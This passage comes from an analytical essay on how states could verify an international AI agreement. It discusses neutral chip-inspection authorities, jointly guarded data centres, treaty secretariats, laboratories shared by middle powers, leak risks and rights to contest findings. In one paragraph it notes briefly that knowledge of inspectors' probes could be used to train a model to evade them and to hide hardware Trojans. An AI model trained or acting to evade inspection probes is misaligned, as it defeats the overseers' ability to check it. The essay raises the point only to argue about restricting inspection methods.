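China also supports a separate organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement founding it in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). Its stated purpose is to promote cooperation and global governance, and Xinhua does not mention inspections.

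If institutes split into two groups, each working mainly with one rival, their findings could be less believable, because laboratories that share a bias add little to one another's results. Institutes from both groups could run a small joint test on an open-weight model, which would reveal few secrets and might show whether they could agree on a method.

### Neutral authorities for chip making

The network tests only models. For chips, Ilhan and colleagues propose neutral verification authorities and ways to share manufacturing data while protecting trade secrets. Such an authority could watch production, take random samples and tell all members whether the chips matched an approved design. With access to TSMC's factories, it would cover most of the world's supply of advanced AI chips. A state without a microscope to inspect chips itself could then rely on the authority instead of the inspected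 party.

The authority would need several costly microscopes to examine enough chips in time. It would also have to start work before the chips were made, so it could do little about those already in data centres.

Chip makers have good reason to object, because their designs and manufacturing methods are among their most valuable secrets, and an authority that held both American and Chinese designs would be an obvious target for spies. The authority could reduce this danger by using separate teams and examining only the parts of a chip that the agreement relies on.

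However, states will not trust an authority just because it is called neutral. If no other laboratory could examine its samples, members would still be relying on an inspector they could not check. The authority could keep sealed duplicates of its samples and let any member that doubted its findings send one to a different laboratory. Duplicate chips might not be identical, but a false report about a whole batch would be much harder to sustain.

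### A jointly guarded data centre

In 2025 Harack and colleagues considered a data centre that rival states would build and guard together. A developer could bring a model or training records there, and all parties could watch the tests. States that cannot make a trusted device of their own would benefit, since they could help build and guard the site.

A shared facility for checking training runs would not have to be large. Repeating a thousandth of the training run in the earlier example would take one AI chip 104 days, or 100 chips about 25 hours. If each chip and its supporting equipment cost $50,000, the hardware for 100 chips would cost $5 million. Guards, buildings and examinations of the equipment would add to this, but many governments could afford a share.

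Developers would be much more worried about theft, because one of their most valuable secrets would be surrounded by guards from rival states, and the host government might seize the building. One answer is to put the data centre in the developer's own country, with foreign guards and no outside connection except a narrow channel for results. The developer's government could still shut it down, but everyone would notice, and no rival would get the weights.

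Choosing the chips is harder, because joint guards cannot detect a circuit hidden in a chip. Sharing the cost would at least help states buy both American and Chinese chips and compare their results, although export controls could prevent some purchases.

### A treaty body with its own technical staff

The draft *International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would create a secretariat with its own technical staff. Because they would work for all the members, these staff should have less reason to favour one government than experts on loan from governments would. The UN panel that reviewed inspections in Iraq preferred UN employees for similar reasons.

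A secretariat could also spread skills by rotating its technical staff. With 100 posts and three-year terms, it would train about 300 people in nine years to examine chips or models. If it reserved some posts for people from states without laboratories, those states would gain people who understood an inspection report and knew what questions to ask.

Recruiting the first 100 people would be difficult because AI developers and chip makers can pay the best experts more. If the secretariat hired most of its specialists from a few American firms, other governments might reasonably see it as another American inspector. The secretariat could put people of different nationalities on each team and train newcomers on open-weight models and older chips. Short contracts would spread the knowledge faster, but the secretariat would lose inspectors just as they became most useful.

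The secretariat would also need people who could examine its instruments, because a neutral staff would not protect it from tampered equipment, such as the camera relays in Iraq.

### A laboratory shared by middle powers

States outside the American–Chinese rivalry, such as Australia in the Lowy Institute's proposal, could build some inspection capacity without waiting for a treaty. In September 2026, the Oxford group that had published Ilhan and colleagues' survey released a paper on the G20's role in sharing computing power fairly. A group of middle powers, which have some technical strength but less influence than the United States or China, could apply the same idea to inspection by sharing one chip laboratory and one team for examining models.

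Sharing a chip laboratory would make financial sense because a single state might need one only a few times a year, whereas ten states could keep its equipment and staff busy. The states could start with chips sold on the open market and open-weight models, which they could inspect without the developer's permission.

States that pool their resources would still need the weights and design files to inspect closed models and chips, and the United States and China could refuse to share them. The group might have some influence as suppliers and customers. For example, TechInsights found South Korean components in some of Huawei's AI processors, and governments could require a foreign inspection before a model is sold in their countries. That requirement could work for commercial models if the market was large enough, but not for a secret model that a developer never meant to sell.

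Membership would also affect how much each rival believed the group. China might discount findings from a laboratory run by Australia, Canada, Japan and Britain, because all four are American allies. Nuclear and chemical inspectors use networks of laboratories from a much wider range of countries, and a middle-power group would be more convincing if its membership were similarly varied.

### Should everyone learn how to inspect?

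Each additional laboratory that handles a secret design increases the risk of a leak. Suppose each laboratory has a 2% chance a year of leaking a design, independently of the others. With three laboratories, the chance of at least one leak in a given year is about 6%. With twenty, it is about 33%. The inspectorate could still qualify twenty laboratories, but choose two by lot to receive the design and keep it with those two. The chance of a leak would then be about 4%.

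Inspection skills can also help an attacker. Someone who knows which altered cells a microscope cannot distinguish can use them to hide a Trojan, and someone who knows the inspectors' probes can train a model to evade them. This is a good reason to restrict the newest methods but a weaker reason to exclude states altogether, because researchers have already published much of this knowledge and the states best able to build a hidden Trojan probably have their own experts. According to the UK AI Security Institute, Canada's AI safety institute suggests a compromise for evaluations, in which evaluators would explain their purpose and methods but withhold dangerous data and details of how to get around a model's safeguards.

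Using more laboratories can delay a single case, since the inspectorate must wait for the slowest one. But having more laboratories available can also shorten the queue, which is one reason the IAEA is looking for more.

Weak laboratories are a more serious problem. Suppose again that parties have broken a rule in 2,000 of 10,000 cases. A strong laboratory detects 90% of violations and wrongly reports 5% of compliant cases. The inspectorate adds two honest but weak laboratories, which detect 60% of violations and wrongly report 20% of compliant cases, and follows the majority. The three laboratories' errors are independent. In the last two rows of the table, there is a 30% chance that the strong laboratory will report a violation whatever it finds.

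| Who decides | Correct reports | False reports | Belief in a violation after a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, honest laboratory | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |
| The same laboratory and two weak ones | 1,584 | 448 | 78% |
| Strong laboratory that may be biased | 1,860 | 2,680 | 41% |
| The same laboratory and two weak ones | 1,613 | 1,178 | 58% |

If the strong laboratory is honest, adding the weak ones makes the inspectorate miss more violations and make more false accusations. If the strong laboratory may be biased, adding the weak ones prevents more than half of the false accusations, but the inspectorate misses some violations. The benefit of spreading the ability to inspect therefore depends on how much states distrust the existing experts.

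An inspectorate could get some of this benefit without giving weak laboratories an equal vote. It could use tests with planted faults to decide which laboratories may report findings, and let the others practise on the same material. The standard should not be so high that only the original laboratories pass.

### What did past treaties give their members?

Two small projects have used arms control records to study who gets the power to inspect. Both drew on data from the Alva Myrdal Centre, a nuclear disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden.

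A team at a hackathon on AI safety in the Global South coded 128 agreements for the authority to see and inspect, the ability to challenge a finding, and the burden of reporting and compliance. Inspection powers and burdens tended to rise together, while the ability to challenge findings lagged behind. Agreements between two parties concentrated inspection powers and heavy obligations. Wider agreements gave members more room for consultation but weaker powers to inspect.

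An AI agreement open to every state might likewise give small members a seat at meetings and a complaints procedure but no effective way to check anything. However, the coding cannot show that wider membership caused the weaker inspection powers. Governments may accept strict inspections only when they face a dangerous rival, and most agreements between such rivals have two parties.

Counting clauses also leaves out how a treaty treats its members in practice. The Non-Proliferation Treaty can look moderate in a coding scheme, even though it requires inspections of states without nuclear weapons and does not subject the recognised nuclear powers' arsenals to the same scrutiny.

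For *Who Watches?* (2026), Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues sorted 99 mechanisms for checking compliance by who carried them out. The work was done during a research sprint in April 2026 and covered 31 agreements made between 1959 and 2015. The results match those of Andersson Sundén and colleagues. The parties carried out nearly all the mechanisms in two-party agreements, but only about half in agreements with more parties. In those larger agreements, bodies created by the treaty carried out 26% of the mechanisms and existing outside bodies 21%.

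International bodies carried out only 21% of all the mechanisms, but 9 of the 13 for challenge inspections, which were used when one party suspected another. International inspectors also tended to have access to wider areas, while parties that inspected each other had more detailed access to particular items.

These results may be compatible with the finding that wider agreements have weaker inspection powers. The hackathon team's 128 agreements included many that relied on declarations and talks, while Chennery and colleagues counted only mechanisms for verifying compliance. Perhaps most wide agreements have little inspection, but the few with a strong inspectorate give it broad powers.

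Both projects are exploratory. Teams completed them quickly, and classifying each treaty clause required judgment. Thirteen challenge mechanisms is a small sample, and they are not independent because negotiators often copy earlier treaties. The records also show what the treaties allowed rather than how often anyone used it. Chennery and colleagues recommend that governments start by overseeing AI companies under two-party agreements, while building up an international inspectorate for the longer term. This order makes sense if the United States and China are the first parties, but other states would have to wait for much of their influence.

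### The right to object

A right to inspect is most useful to a state that can analyse what its inspectors bring back. Without a laboratory, a state can still count chips, check seals and interview staff, but it has to give a suspicious chip to someone else to analyse. A right to contest a finding takes less equipment to use. The table compares some rights that an AI agreement could include.

| Right | What a state without a laboratory could do | What it would still need |
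|---|---|---|
| Send inspectors | Count chips, check seals, interview staff | Another laboratory for deep inspection |
| Request an inspection | Name a suspicious site or model | Some evidence, and an inspectorate able to act on it |
| See the evidence | Ask outside experts to review images, logs or test results | Permission where the evidence contains secrets |
| Demand a second analysis | Have a duplicate sample or another copy of a model examined | A qualified laboratory with different loyalties and methods |
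| Record an objection | Attach its reasons to the inspection report | Advisers who understand the report |

A second analysis would probably help most. In the earlier example, an unbiased, independent second laboratory confirmed most of the correct accusations and very few of the false ones. A state asked to impose sanctions could demand this check even if it had no chemists, microscopes or AI researchers.

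The accused state should not choose the second laboratory alone, because a friendly laboratory could clear it every time. The inspectorate could instead draw a laboratory by lot from those that neither the accused nor the accuser controls. If the first two laboratories disagreed, it could draw a third. The inspectorate would also need to set a deadline for this process, or a guilty state could use objections to delay sanctions until it had finished a forbidden training run.

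For a closed model, the second team would need access to the same copy of the weights and the records of the first team's tests. Otherwise it could object to the conclusion but not test it, like readers of METR's redacted report on Anthropic. An agreement could let a small panel of experts from several countries see the secrets on behalf of everyone else.

The right to contest an accusation doesn't help if an inspector stays silent about a friendly state's violation. To address such silence, states without laboratories would also need to be able to question findings of compliance and request an inspection when none has taken place. A small state might not dare to request an inspection of a great power's friend, so the automatic trigger that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose would be especially useful to it.
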